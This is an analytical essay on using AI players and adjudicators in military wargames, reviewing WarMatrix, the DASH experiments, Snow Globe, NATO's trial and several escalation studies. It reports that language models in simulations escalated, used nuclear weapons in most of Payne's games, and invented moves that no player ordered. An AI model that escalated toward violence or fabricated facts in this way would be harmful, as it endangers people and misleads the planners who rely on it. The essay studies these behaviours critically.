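Officials have since described the human role in several ways. A spokesperson told Defense News that WarMatrix has "human on the loop adjudication". Lawhead said of adjudication, "Instead of humans doing it, we can do it virtually." After the system's first game, the U.S. Air Force described it as keeping human judgement "central to planning and adjudication". These descriptions could all be true of different modes of one system, so a sponsor who receives a WarMatrix result would still have to ask which mode produced it.

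The spokesperson had already said that the government would lead the integration itself and not outsource the design, so the service's having no plan to invite bids as of April 2026 does not mean that it has dropped the project.

### Where the time goes

That first game, GE 26, ended on 27 March 2026 in Alexandria, Virginia. It covered a little more than six simulated days in two weeks, so it ran at less than half real-time speed. The target in the request is about 23,000 times faster than that.

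Participants in GE 26, who included planners from several services and allied countries, spent the two weeks planning moves that the software then helped to adjudicate with physics-based models. The exercise was not a failed attempt at the headline speed target. That speed has little to do with a game of this kind, because even if the computing had taken no time, the participants would still have needed most of the two weeks to make their decisions.

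The U.S. Air Force does claim a large saving elsewhere in the process, in the time needed to develop a wargame or an operation plan. According to a slide in its *WarMatrix* briefing, more than 150 users demonstrated a 70 to 80% cut. The number of users matches the attendance at GE 26, so the claim probably rests on that game. The slide gives no baseline or method of measurement. A two-week event cannot directly show a reduction in a year of preparation, so the figure is presumably an estimate against earlier games, made by the organisation that built the system.

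Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak support for removing players. Lawhead said a traditional Air Force game takes six months to a year to prepare, which includes building both sides, working out their logistics and deciding how to adjudicate. For a game with a year of preparation and two weeks of play, cutting the preparation by 75% would save 39 weeks, while replacing every player with a program would save two weeks at most.

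Human adjudication also takes time. Lawhead described people sitting around a table after each move to work out who won and what forces remained. The briefing lists "100% engagement adjudication" among WarMatrix's functions, and AFSIM, the simulation framework that GenWar also uses, generates the outcomes. Software can thus calculate the result of every fight while officers still decide whether to fight. The Army staff college divided the work similarly.

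Automating the calculation shortens the wait between moves without changing who makes them. The same is true of smaller tasks. For example, the Department of the Air Force wants language models to transcribe commanders' discussions as they happen, which would save analysts some typing and arguably give them better evidence of what the players were thinking.

Running a large number of games requires either automated play or a much smaller human game, because a staff prepares a scenario once but every run has to be played. A thousand two-week games in succession would take 38 years, however quickly the scenario was prepared. Someone who wants results sooner can therefore get most of what they want by automating preparation and adjudication, but a thousand independent plays of a long campaign would require removing the players from nearly all of them.

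The Air Force's plans for AI players are more modest than its request. The WarMatrix roadmap runs to fiscal year 2032, and according to the briefing, the first software release is due in winter 2026 and the second in spring 2027. The roadmap lists "User vs AI" among its development efforts, next to AI that generates courses of action, but has no entry for AI playing AI. Under this plan, at least one side keeps a human player, so the pace of the game depends on how fast that person thinks.

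### DASH and the quality of fast options

The best-known figures for AI's speed advantage come from a different set of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). DASH tests AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The scenarios are simulated, but the tools are meant for real operations.

In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, seven teams of developers built software to choose the best weapon for a target. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that runs the series, gave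 different numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, and that the software produced ten options to people's three, which is roughly three times as many. Henley's official account may describe the most productive tools, but neither source explains the difference.

It is also unclear what made an option good. Henley says the software was as accurate as humans, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude said the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable", giving the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. Claude blamed some of this on the two weeks of development, and expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable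 future".

The eight seconds also exclude the time a person needs to check the options. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. An officer who spent thirty seconds on each would need two and a half hours, much longer than the 16 minutes that people took without the machine. If the officer wanted only one workable option and the tool was right 70% of the time, he or she would check 1.4 options on average and finish in under a minute. The time saved therefore depends on whether the commander wants an acceptable answer or the best of 300, and on whether the officer can recognise a bad option in thirty seconds.

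DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber with the tankers, jamming and reconnaissance to support it. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the machines took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The best machine solutions were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for the options people produced.

If the scoring was sound, this result undercuts the common assumption that people are slower but better. However, the 97% is the score of the best machine, while the 48% seems to describe human performance in general. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average against the average. Henley does not report who judged the options or what an option needed in order to pass. It would help to know why trained operators failed more than half the time, since a test that fails options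 for omissions a crew would normally correct later will favour software that fills in every field.

Weather is a particular worry because of the infrared weapon in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added airfield closures and delays by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, said that weather was not a primary focus. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the event, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that including it was important. The 97% is evidence that the earlier fault has gone only if the judges failed options that ignored the weather. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which sounds more like a useful draft than a finished plan.

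Later experiments have added less evidence on quality. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) covers a larger trial in May 2026 that combined several tools. Ohlund said afterwards that analysis was continuing but that early trends showed a "significant acceleration" in decisions. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another two-week event, in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew. The organisers collected data on workload and concluded that air and space operators face much the same decision problems.

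The DASH series supports the speed argument's claim that machines can propose options much faster than people. It gives less support to the conclusion that people should make fewer decisions, because people still made the final ones. The term "on the loop" can obscure that role. Ohlund uses it when the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". If nothing happens until that person decides, the design is in the loop by the definitions for simulated decisions, and much of the speed comes from automating the work before the choice.

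Applying the results to wargames requires a further inference, because the tasks differ. A battle manager's tool has to find a weapon that will work, while an AI player in the strait has to decide whether Red would use a weapon at all, which tactical validity scores don't measure.

### Whether a faster rival changes the answer

The remaining premise is that US forces must make decisions faster than any adversary, which Henley (2026) states as an imperative in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The evidence that rivals are faster, or soon will be, is thin. In 2023 Caffrey thought it unlikely that China, Russia or Iran would catch up quickly in wargaming. Caffrey wrote that China was spending money and talent on software but could not learn well from games because its culture does not accept failure. Caffrey gave no data for this sweeping claim, and allowed that China had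 the infrastructure if attitudes changed. The assessment is also three years old, which is a long time in AI. The Air Force is evidently still trying to find out how adversaries might use AI in war. Losey reported in November 2026 that it was working with the intelligence agencies on the question, and Niewood said that adversaries' guardrails "may or may not be different".

Even if Red decides faster, how much it benefits depends on what else takes time. Two patrol boats that need 20 minutes to reach a tanker still need 20 minutes if a program orders them out in a second. If Blue's staff spends 16 of those minutes finding options, Blue loses badly because it has only four left to move the frigate. If a tool finds the options in eight seconds and the captain thinks for two minutes, Blue has almost 18 minutes left. Removing the captain would save those two minutes but lose the captain's judgement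 about whether to risk a war. Two minutes might decide the outcome against an incoming missile, so the argument for removing the captain is much stronger for air defence than for a boarding.

None of this bears directly on who should play an analytical wargame months before any crisis. A fast rival is a reason to include a fast Red. The staff can measure how much a delay matters by having some officers play Blue against an AI Red that acts within seconds, and others against the same Red with its orders held back for ten minutes. For that test, Blue must consist of people deciding at their ordinary speed.

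## Runs without people and how their decisions differ from human ones

If a program plays Blue as well as Red, and software determines the results, the strait game becomes an out-of-the-loop run. Such runs were possible long before language models. By 1984 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had developed a system for analysing worldwide conventional and nuclear strategy, in response to an initiative by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Bennett and Davis (1984) report in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that programs could replace any or all of the system's players.

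RAND combined combat simulations with AI models that included expert systems. In the strait, stored rules would determine whether Red's patrol boats stopped a tanker, and a combat simulation would calculate the losses if someone fired. Bennett and Davis found it very hard to learn how to use people and machines together effectively, and NATO was still experimenting with ways to do this in 2025.

### One turn with nobody at the table

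Snow Globe, the software by Hogan and Brennen, automates games in which players may propose anything, which RAND's rules could not easily handle. It has three kinds of agent. A player agent answers for one leader or official, a team agent represents a group that must give a single answer, and a control agent moderates and adjudicates. The strait game would run as follows:

1. A person writes the opening situation, a short persona for each player and the number of turns, then starts the run. The control can also draft the situation from a brief prompt.
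2. The control sends Red's player the history of the game so far, Red's persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The language model replies that two patrol boats will stop the next tanker.
3. The control asks Blue the same question without revealing Red's answer. If Blue is a team, the software asks the admiral, the lawyer and the diplomat separately, and a designated leader merges their answers.
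4. The control gives both plans to a language model and instructs it to weave them into "a cohesive narrative" of the next two days.
5. The software adds this narrative to the history, which the players receive on the next turn. A designer who wants fog of war can give each side its own incomplete history.
6. After the last turn, the control answers questions about the record, such as whether Blue ever consulted a lawyer.

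The language model also has to supply events that no leader ordered, such as a riot in the port. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction is enough. They argue that hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, makes open-ended games possible, because inventing a plausible plan takes the same ability.

The most common faults in Snow Globe's adjudication are narratives that repeat the previous turn and narratives that invent plans no player stated. If the control writes that Blue has mined the strait when nobody ordered it, a human captain will object. In a run without people, the mines go into the history and both sides plan around them for the rest of the campaign. The AI players have only the history to work from, so they cannot distinguish the mistake from a fact. SAGE, the series of solo games that Wargaming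 Weekly reviewed, also has an all-AI mode, which its developers admit goes "off the rails".

The team agent removes discussion among its members, so the lawyer can't talk the admiral out of an order. A dissenting view is lost unless the leader includes it in the summary.

### NATO's experiment with and without people

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tried an AI-only game before it added people. Its three-phase experiment of 28 November 2025, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, tested how well language models could rule on moves, help players, run a faction by themselves and generate scenarios.

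In the opening phase, AI played a complete wargame alone. The story held together well, but there were "critical procedural failures". The centre gives no examples, but in the strait, the AI might vividly describe a boarding by a patrol boat that had already used its move. People then joined for a cooperative playtest, in which the AI helped with adjudication, explained the rules and interpreted what the players meant. It taught the game well but was weak at carrying out moves accurately. In the last phase, the team rewrote the rules in structured formats and repeated the cooperative test. For example, a prose rule that patrol boats can board nearby ships might be split into separate fields for the unit, the maximum distance and the number of moves used. Compliance with the rules and the clarity of rulings improved significantly.

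| | Original rules | Structured rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Coherent story, critical procedural failures | No test reported |
| People and AI | Good teaching, weak execution | Better compliance, clearer rulings |

Because of the empty cell, this sequence can't establish that people fixed the AI's mistakes. When people joined, the AI's job changed from playing a whole game to assisting with one, so any difference between those phases could come from the easier job. The AI's execution was also still weak with people present. The clearest improvement came after the rules changed, and people were at the table both before and after that change. That comparison is also imperfect, because the team had more practice by then.

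An AI-only game with structured rules would have helped show whether the format or the involvement of people was mainly responsible for reducing the procedural failures. The centre also reports no error counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Andras, a wargame designer who contributed to the game, concluded that AI can give designers and facilitators meaningful help "when properly structured". This is a reasonable reading of the last phase, and it does not imply that AI can replace the players.

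### Three standards for an AI player

Even if an AI player follows every rule, a sponsor may learn nothing about human decisions from its choices. Whether those choices can substitute for human ones depends on which of three standards the sponsor needs the AI player to meet.

- **Playing well** means achieving the side's aims against strong opposition.
- **Playing as people do** means making the choices that people in the same position would make, about as often as they would make them, mistakes included.
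- **Playing as a particular adversary would** means choosing as Red's actual leaders would, given their doctrine, their rivalries and what they wrongly believe about Blue.

A program can meet one standard and fail the others. Suppose an AI Red sends two hundred fishing boats into the strait to wear out Blue's escorts. The move may be excellent, and Blue's staff should want to know about it. But if human players almost never think of it, the program isn't playing as people do. And if Red's navy has no authority over fishing boats, the real Red would not make that move.

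### Playing well

*Human vs. Machine* recounts how programs have played better than people at Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II. Those games have an agreed way to win, so it is easy to judge whether a program plays better than a person. Military simulations often have no agreed way to win, but a tournament can set one.

The US Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it has no results yet. Harper reports that service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play online against a program made by the company Strategy Robot. Officials describe the program as a "highly trained adversary" that uses computational game theory, the mathematics of choosing against an opponent who is also choosing, and adapts its plans during the game.

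A high win rate would show that the program can beat the people who entered when they play in this software. The wins could come from good tactics or from a quirk of the simulation that no real fleet could exploit, and someone would have to study the games to find out which. The humans will have four months and an AI review tool to help them improve, so their March results may be more informative than their December ones.

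Harper's account of the announcement gives no indication that the program imitates the choices of ordinary officers or of any particular navy. The tournament could still help with imitating ordinary officers' choices, because its logs may show what people did in positions that the program also faced.

### Playing as people do

*Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, tests this standard directly. The researchers gave the same fictional crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The players advised the US president on a stand-off between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. On the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second, they responded to China after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. They had 21 possible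 actions across the two moves.

The people and the models played separately. A single model wrote an imaginary discussion among six advisers, with backgrounds based on those of the real participants, and then recorded the team's choices. The researchers ran 80 of these games for each configuration.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts'. The more capable models did so for fewer actions, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the rates matched. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a gap of less than roughly 18 percentage points would not count as significant for an action that about half the teams chose.

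The models matched the experts more closely in which factors affected their choices. The experts' choices changed with China's posture, but not detectably with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. The same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5's choices also changed with the crew's training.

Of the human teams that favoured de-escalation on the first move, 65% turned aggressive on the second. The models did so more often, at 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so GPT-4's difference could easily be chance. Adding the president's three priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 may have given more weight to the top priority, protecting American lives.

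A longer imaginary discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but it made all three models choose more actions in total than the experts did. Tuning the prompt to bring one measure closer to human decisions can therefore move another further from them.

The organisers had scripted the second move, so nothing a team did on the first could alter it. This kept the comparison fair, but it also prevented early differences from growing. In a fifteen-turn strait game, one shot that experts would not have fired changes the situation for every later decision. The study is therefore decent evidence that models of that generation broadly resembled experts on two separate choices, but weak evidence about how a whole campaign would go.

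### Eight nations governed by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which choices accumulated over 14 simulated days. Eight agents, all running on the same language model, each governed a fictional nation. The researchers based the nations loosely on real ones, and some wanted to overturn the international order. Each day, an agent wrote down its private reasoning and could then choose up to three actions, besides sending messages. The full list of 27 actions ranged from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 described the consequences before the next day began.

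The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from each of three openings (no incident, an invasion or a cyberattack), for a total of 150 runs. They measured escalation by scoring every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike.

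Average scores rose from start to end for every model and opening, although most increases were not statistically significant. No model de-escalated significantly. With no opening incident, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26, and scores in some runs jumped by more than half in a single turn. All the models tended to build up their forces.

Use of nuclear weapons varied enormously between models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them. With no opening incident, nuclear strikes made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, but this amounted to 1.2 strikes per run because the eight nations take several hundred actions in a fortnight. GPT-4-Base averaged about 20 strikes per run, and once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

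Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its models are now outdated. Because no people played the game, it can't show that the models escalated more than people would have. The researchers note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but those players faced other scenarios and options. The game also had no winner, and no real leader's record to compare with the models' choices, so it tests none of the three standards. It does measure how violent certain models were in one set-up, which is useful to know before choosing one to play Red.

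### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a similar study with much newer models and found far more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in crises loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 options formed a ladder from complete surrender (−95) through tactical nuclear use (450) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models could not see these values. Tactical use here meant strikes on military targets in the disputed area, short of an all-out attack on the other country.

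At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for forty turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

Payne's 95% can't be compared directly with Rivera's 0.21%, because Payne counts the games in which any nuclear use occurred, while Rivera and colleagues report nuclear use as a share of all actions. GPT-3.5's 1.2 strikes per run would look much more alarming by Payne's measure.

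Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. The models could follow the score, and in one game Claude wrote that a lead of 3.98 put it "close to total victory". A concession would lose ground unless the opponent conceded at least as much, which makes it less surprising that no model ever picked any of the eight conciliatory options. Payne suggests that training makes capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation, and the experiment does not rule it out.

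Accidents pushed in the same direction, because an action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of moving up the ladder by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Payne's figures, including the 95%, count the level where an action ended up rather than the level the model chose. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower level and reached all-out war by accident. Leaving out accidents would probably not change the 95% much, because the models chose high options so often.

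For game designers, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in all of its appearances in games with a deadline, but in only 17% of its appearances in open-ended games. Against the other models, it won 75% of the games with a deadline and none of the open-ended ones. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may account for part of the change. Even so, the strait game has a thirty-day deadline, and telling the AI players about it may change how the war unfolds.

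Payne's win rates show only how well the models play against other models under these rules. The study has no human players, so it does not test whether the models choose as people do. Payne instead compares the results with history and offers two explanations for the difference. The models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962, or human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because eighty years of nuclear weapons may be too short a record to judge it by. Payne regards AI simulation as a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning.

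Having officers play the same game would be a good start. If they also used nuclear weapons in most games, the rules would be the likelier cause of the models' nuclear use, and if they rarely did, the models would be. Studying the results closely would also take time, because the 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or 52 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

### What RAND's early games found

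The suspicion that programs are readier than people to use nuclear weapons goes back to the Cold War. It rests largely on a 2021 article by J. R. Emery about political-military wargaming at RAND in the 1950s. *Human vs. Machine* summarises Emery as finding that when the US military first tried to replace human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear use became more common. According to Rivera and colleagues, Emery attributes this to the models not accounting enough for the non-material costs of war. On this view, people develop empathy in a wargame because a realistic game makes them feel the weight of their decisions.

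This result bears on whether programs play as people do, and it provides the human comparison that Payne's and Rivera's studies lack. But the programs of that period had almost nothing in common with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about Hiroshima and can write movingly about it. The old result is a reason to check new AI players, but it doesn't predict how they will behave.

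The games behind Emery's finding may have differed in their rules as well as their players. Hogan and Brennen describe two rival versions of a Cold War game that RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built in the 1950s. They use the pair to contrast games with fixed moves and set consequences with games in which players can propose anything. If Emery's finding comes from comparing games like these, it can't show that removing people was enough to cause the extra nuclear use.

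Emery's explanation fits Payne's game fairly well, since Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as instruments, without horror. But the rules penalized them only through losses of territory and military forces, not for civilian deaths. A consequence that the rules leave out can affect play only if players consider it anyway, as human players apparently did at RAND.

### Playing as a particular adversary would

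An AI player meant to portray Red's admiral must at least behave differently when the admiral's description changes. Hogan and Brennen tested this with two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that want the same province. They told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to pursue the national goal even if that meant starting a war (a hawk). They ran a single one-year move twenty times for each pairing. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, in 4 of 20 when only Crimsonia had a hawk, and in 14 of 20 with two hawks.

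The rise from 4 to 14 is too large to plausibly be luck, but chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 1 and 4 about a third of the time. Hogan and Brennen themselves caution against relying heavily on the raw probabilities. The hawks' instructions also mention starting a war, so the result may show only that the model follows instructions, which is much less demanding than portraying a hawkish leader.

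*Human vs. Machine* found no such effect. Describing every team member as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the team's choices. Hogan and Brennen note the contrast but do not resolve it. One possible reason is that Hogan and Brennen's personas set goals for a leader, while those in *Human vs. Machine* described the characters of advisers who already had orders from the president. League and Dawson's AI players avoided war in a nuclear crisis until Red received an explicit objective, which would fit this explanation.

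If a model's decisions change with the goals it is given but not with the character it is assigned, AI players will be poor at representing the differences between admirals who have the same orders. Giving Red's commander ten "personas" would then be like having the same commander play ten times.

Larger models generally seem to capture a persona's nuances more faithfully. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games that the CIA ran with In-Q-Tel, which built Snow Globe. In testing, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when this contradicted its persona, and GPT-3.5 did so less. In an April 2025 game that used GPT-4o, six players could choose AI assistants with labels such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor", and the assistants responded in distinct ways. These are observations from a few games and not measurements.

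Payne's games suggest that a model can keep its own habits when it plays a role. Every model led both the cautious state and the one with an unpredictable premier, and each kept its characteristic style on both sides. Payne presents this as reassurance that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results. It is a problem for a staff that wants to see how Red's leader would behave, because changing the model could affect Red's behavior more than changing the leader. The role did have some influence on wording. When Gemini led the state with the unpredictable premier, it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, and the profile it had received used the same word.

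*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's simulations were in English, and cites earlier research in which models expressed different values when prompted in Arabic. This matters for simulating Red, whose cabinet presumably does not deliberate in English.

None of these studies compares an AI leader with the real one. Brennan and colleagues built some personas of historical foreign leaders from public sources such as Wikipedia and found that personas can significantly shape a game, but they do not report whether the personas decided as the leaders had. Wolfe's Arctic game came closer to a test, because experts on Russia judged the AI's moves and found them recognisable but too measured. Their judgment is limited evidence, however, because experts and language models learn about Russia from many of the same books and can share the same mistakes.

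In-Q-Tel has also connected Snow Globe to a collection of 496 historical crises, which would allow a stricter check. A researcher could have a model play Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis and compare its choices with his. But any large language model has been trained on accounts of how that crisis ended, so it could repeat what Khrushchev did without being able to predict what he would have done next.

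A better test would use decisions that leaders make after the model's training has ended, with the staff recording the AI's prediction before the real decision is known. Decisions for war are too rare for this, but smaller decisions happen often enough. For example, a coastguard that inspects every ship in a strait has to decide several times a week what to do with a captain who refuses to stop.

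## Human judgement only at the design and selection stages

No human plays in an out-of-the-loop run. People use their judgement only at the design stage, when they write the instructions, and at the selection stage, when they decide what to do with the results. Blue's staff might describe the strait to a set of AI players on Monday afternoon, leave a thousand runs going overnight, and recommend a plan to the fleet commander on Tuesday.

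Some practitioners already work roughly this way. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), James Moorhouse, who runs wargames in Australia, describes AI agents that draft the scenario, play Red and make a first attempt at the adjudication and the report. Moorhouse sets the objectives, checks the agents' work against a baseline and takes responsibility for the result.

### What people still choose

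The staff makes at least eight kinds of choice before the runs and four after them.

| Stage | Choice | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Question | Can eight escorts keep ships moving for thirty days without a shooting war? |
| Design | Objectives | Red wants to inspect ships, or to shut Blue out |
| Design | Personas | Red's admiral is cautious and distrusts the coastguard |
| Design | Permitted moves | Red may board, follow or fire, but has no mines |
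| Design | Model | Which language model plays Red, and how random its output is |
| Design | Adjudication rules | A collision table, or a language model's opinion |
| Design | Measure of success | Fuel delivered, or days without a shot |
| Design | Stopping rule | Day thirty or the first shot, and whether the players know |
| Selection | Which runs to read | The twelve most violent, or fifty at random |
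| Selection | What counts as an error | A captain who fires without orders |
| Selection | Which outliers to keep | The one run in which Red's coastguard mutinies |
| Selection | Which plan to carry forward | Convoys or the longer route |

The objective that the staff gives Red can change whether eight escorts look sufficient, even when the map, forces and rules are identical. If the staff tells Red to inspect every passing ship, a tanker that stops and opens its holds satisfies Red, thirty days can pass without a shot, and the escorts may look ample. If the staff tells Red to end Blue's use of the strait, the tanker's compliance does not achieve Red's objective, and the same escorts may look hopelessly inadequate.

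Choosing which runs to count can also change the conclusion. Suppose 200 of 1,000 convoy runs end in war, and in 120 of those the war began when the AI captain of a patrol boat fired without orders. One analyst calls this a software fault and removes the 120 runs, which leaves 80 wars in 880 runs, or 9%. Another keeps them because real captains sometimes fire without orders, and reports 20%. If the fleet commander will accept up to a 10% risk of war, the convoy plan passes with the first analyst and fails with the second, although both choices are defensible and the events in each run are the same.

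### League and Dawson's three cases

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, have tried changing an AI player's objective. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a military crisis over an old border dispute. In the first case, both sides set their own agendas. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns. Studies by Rivera and Payne had led League and Dawson to expect worse, so in the second case they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third case, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the crisis ended in nuclear use.

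League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games comes from the objectives rather than the model's disposition. If they are right, earlier studies measured the effects of the games' objectives more than the dispositions of the models playing them.

They offer this as an alternative to the explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), by Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley. Panda and Reddie point to the models' training data. The classic texts of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to end a war or accept losing one. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are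 mostly missing from the training data. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but do not test it.

League and Dawson played each case only a few times, and they say that this is too few to decide between the explanations. Suppose they had played the second and third cases three times each, and only the three games of the third case had turned violent. If the objective made no difference, three violent games out of six would all fall in the third case by chance one time in twenty. They also don't say whether Red kept its new weapons in the third case. If it did, the objective may have mattered only in combination with those weapons.

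More runs would show whether the objective matters, but not necessarily why. A model trained on many texts about coercion may not use it until someone gives it a goal, in which case both explanations are right. The two peaceful cases are evidence only against a crude version of Panda and Reddie's view, in which models escalate in every game.

League and Dawson's proposed experiment has the same limit. They would fix one version of one model and one scenario, then vary whether players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a menu or write them freely. (Payne's game assigned goals and used a menu, while theirs at first did neither.) A few hundred runs would probably be enough to measure the effect of the game's design. But every run would use the same model, so the experiment could not test the effect of training. To test that, researchers would need to compare differently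 trained models, which League and Dawson propose as a later study, or give officers the same objective. If the officers also used nuclear weapons, the objective alone would be enough to explain why the models did.

One existing experiment varied both the game and the model. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), AI players chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player's best outcome was to attack alone, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other side attacked. Each version was played 80 times in total across four models. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. Adding a third player raised this to 81%, and adding a channel for public messages lowered it to 42.5%.

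In another version, Chupilkin told the players that the game would last exactly ten periods, and every game ended in war. All the versions had a ten-period limit, so the only difference was what the players knew. Attacking is the better choice in the last period, which removes the reason for restraint in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Sixty of the 80 wars began in the first period.

The models also differed greatly. Across all versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Claude Sonnet's. Sonnet had no wars in the basic version but had war in every game with a known end. Neither the model nor the game alone explains that pattern. Testing a model before choosing it can also mislead, since a staff that tried Sonnet in the basic version would have judged it peaceful.

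### The winning plan looks better than it is

Selecting plans by score favours lucky ones even if the design is perfect. Suppose the staff scores 1,000 equally good candidate plans for the escorts. Luck in the simulation runs adds random error to each plan's score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. When the staff picks the plan with the highest score, it gets the one with the luckiest runs, which is no better than the others.

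The expected size of that luck depends on the number of plans. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the average of the largest of *n* independent, normally distributed errors as about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations. For 1,000 plans this is 3.24, so the winning plan's score is about 32 points too high on average. The overstatement would be 15 points with ten plans and 25 with a hundred. Running more plans therefore makes the winner's score less trustworthy, although the overstatement grows more and more slowly.

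*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Even if nobody cheats or favours a plan, and each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen plan will still tend to be too high.

Running the winning plan again with new random draws shows that luck inflated its first score. If every plan is really worth 50 points, the winner will have scored about 82, but its new score will usually fall between 30 and 70 because the earlier luck does not carry over. The staff must then discard the first score, since averaging the two would typically give about 66, which is still 16 points too high.

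A staff can do this with little computing in two rounds. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so giving each of the top 20 plans 25 times as many fresh runs cuts it from 10 points to 2. The second round needs half as many runs as the first (20 × 25 = 500 batches, against 1,000). If the 20 plans are equally good, the new winner's score is too high by less than four points, and a last set of fresh runs for that plan alone removes this remaining bias.

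Real plans differ in quality, which makes choosing by score more sensible. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirms that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart. If the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 46 points above the average, and half of that margin will be luck. The staff has found a good plan but would be wrong to promise the commander the 23 points that came from luck.

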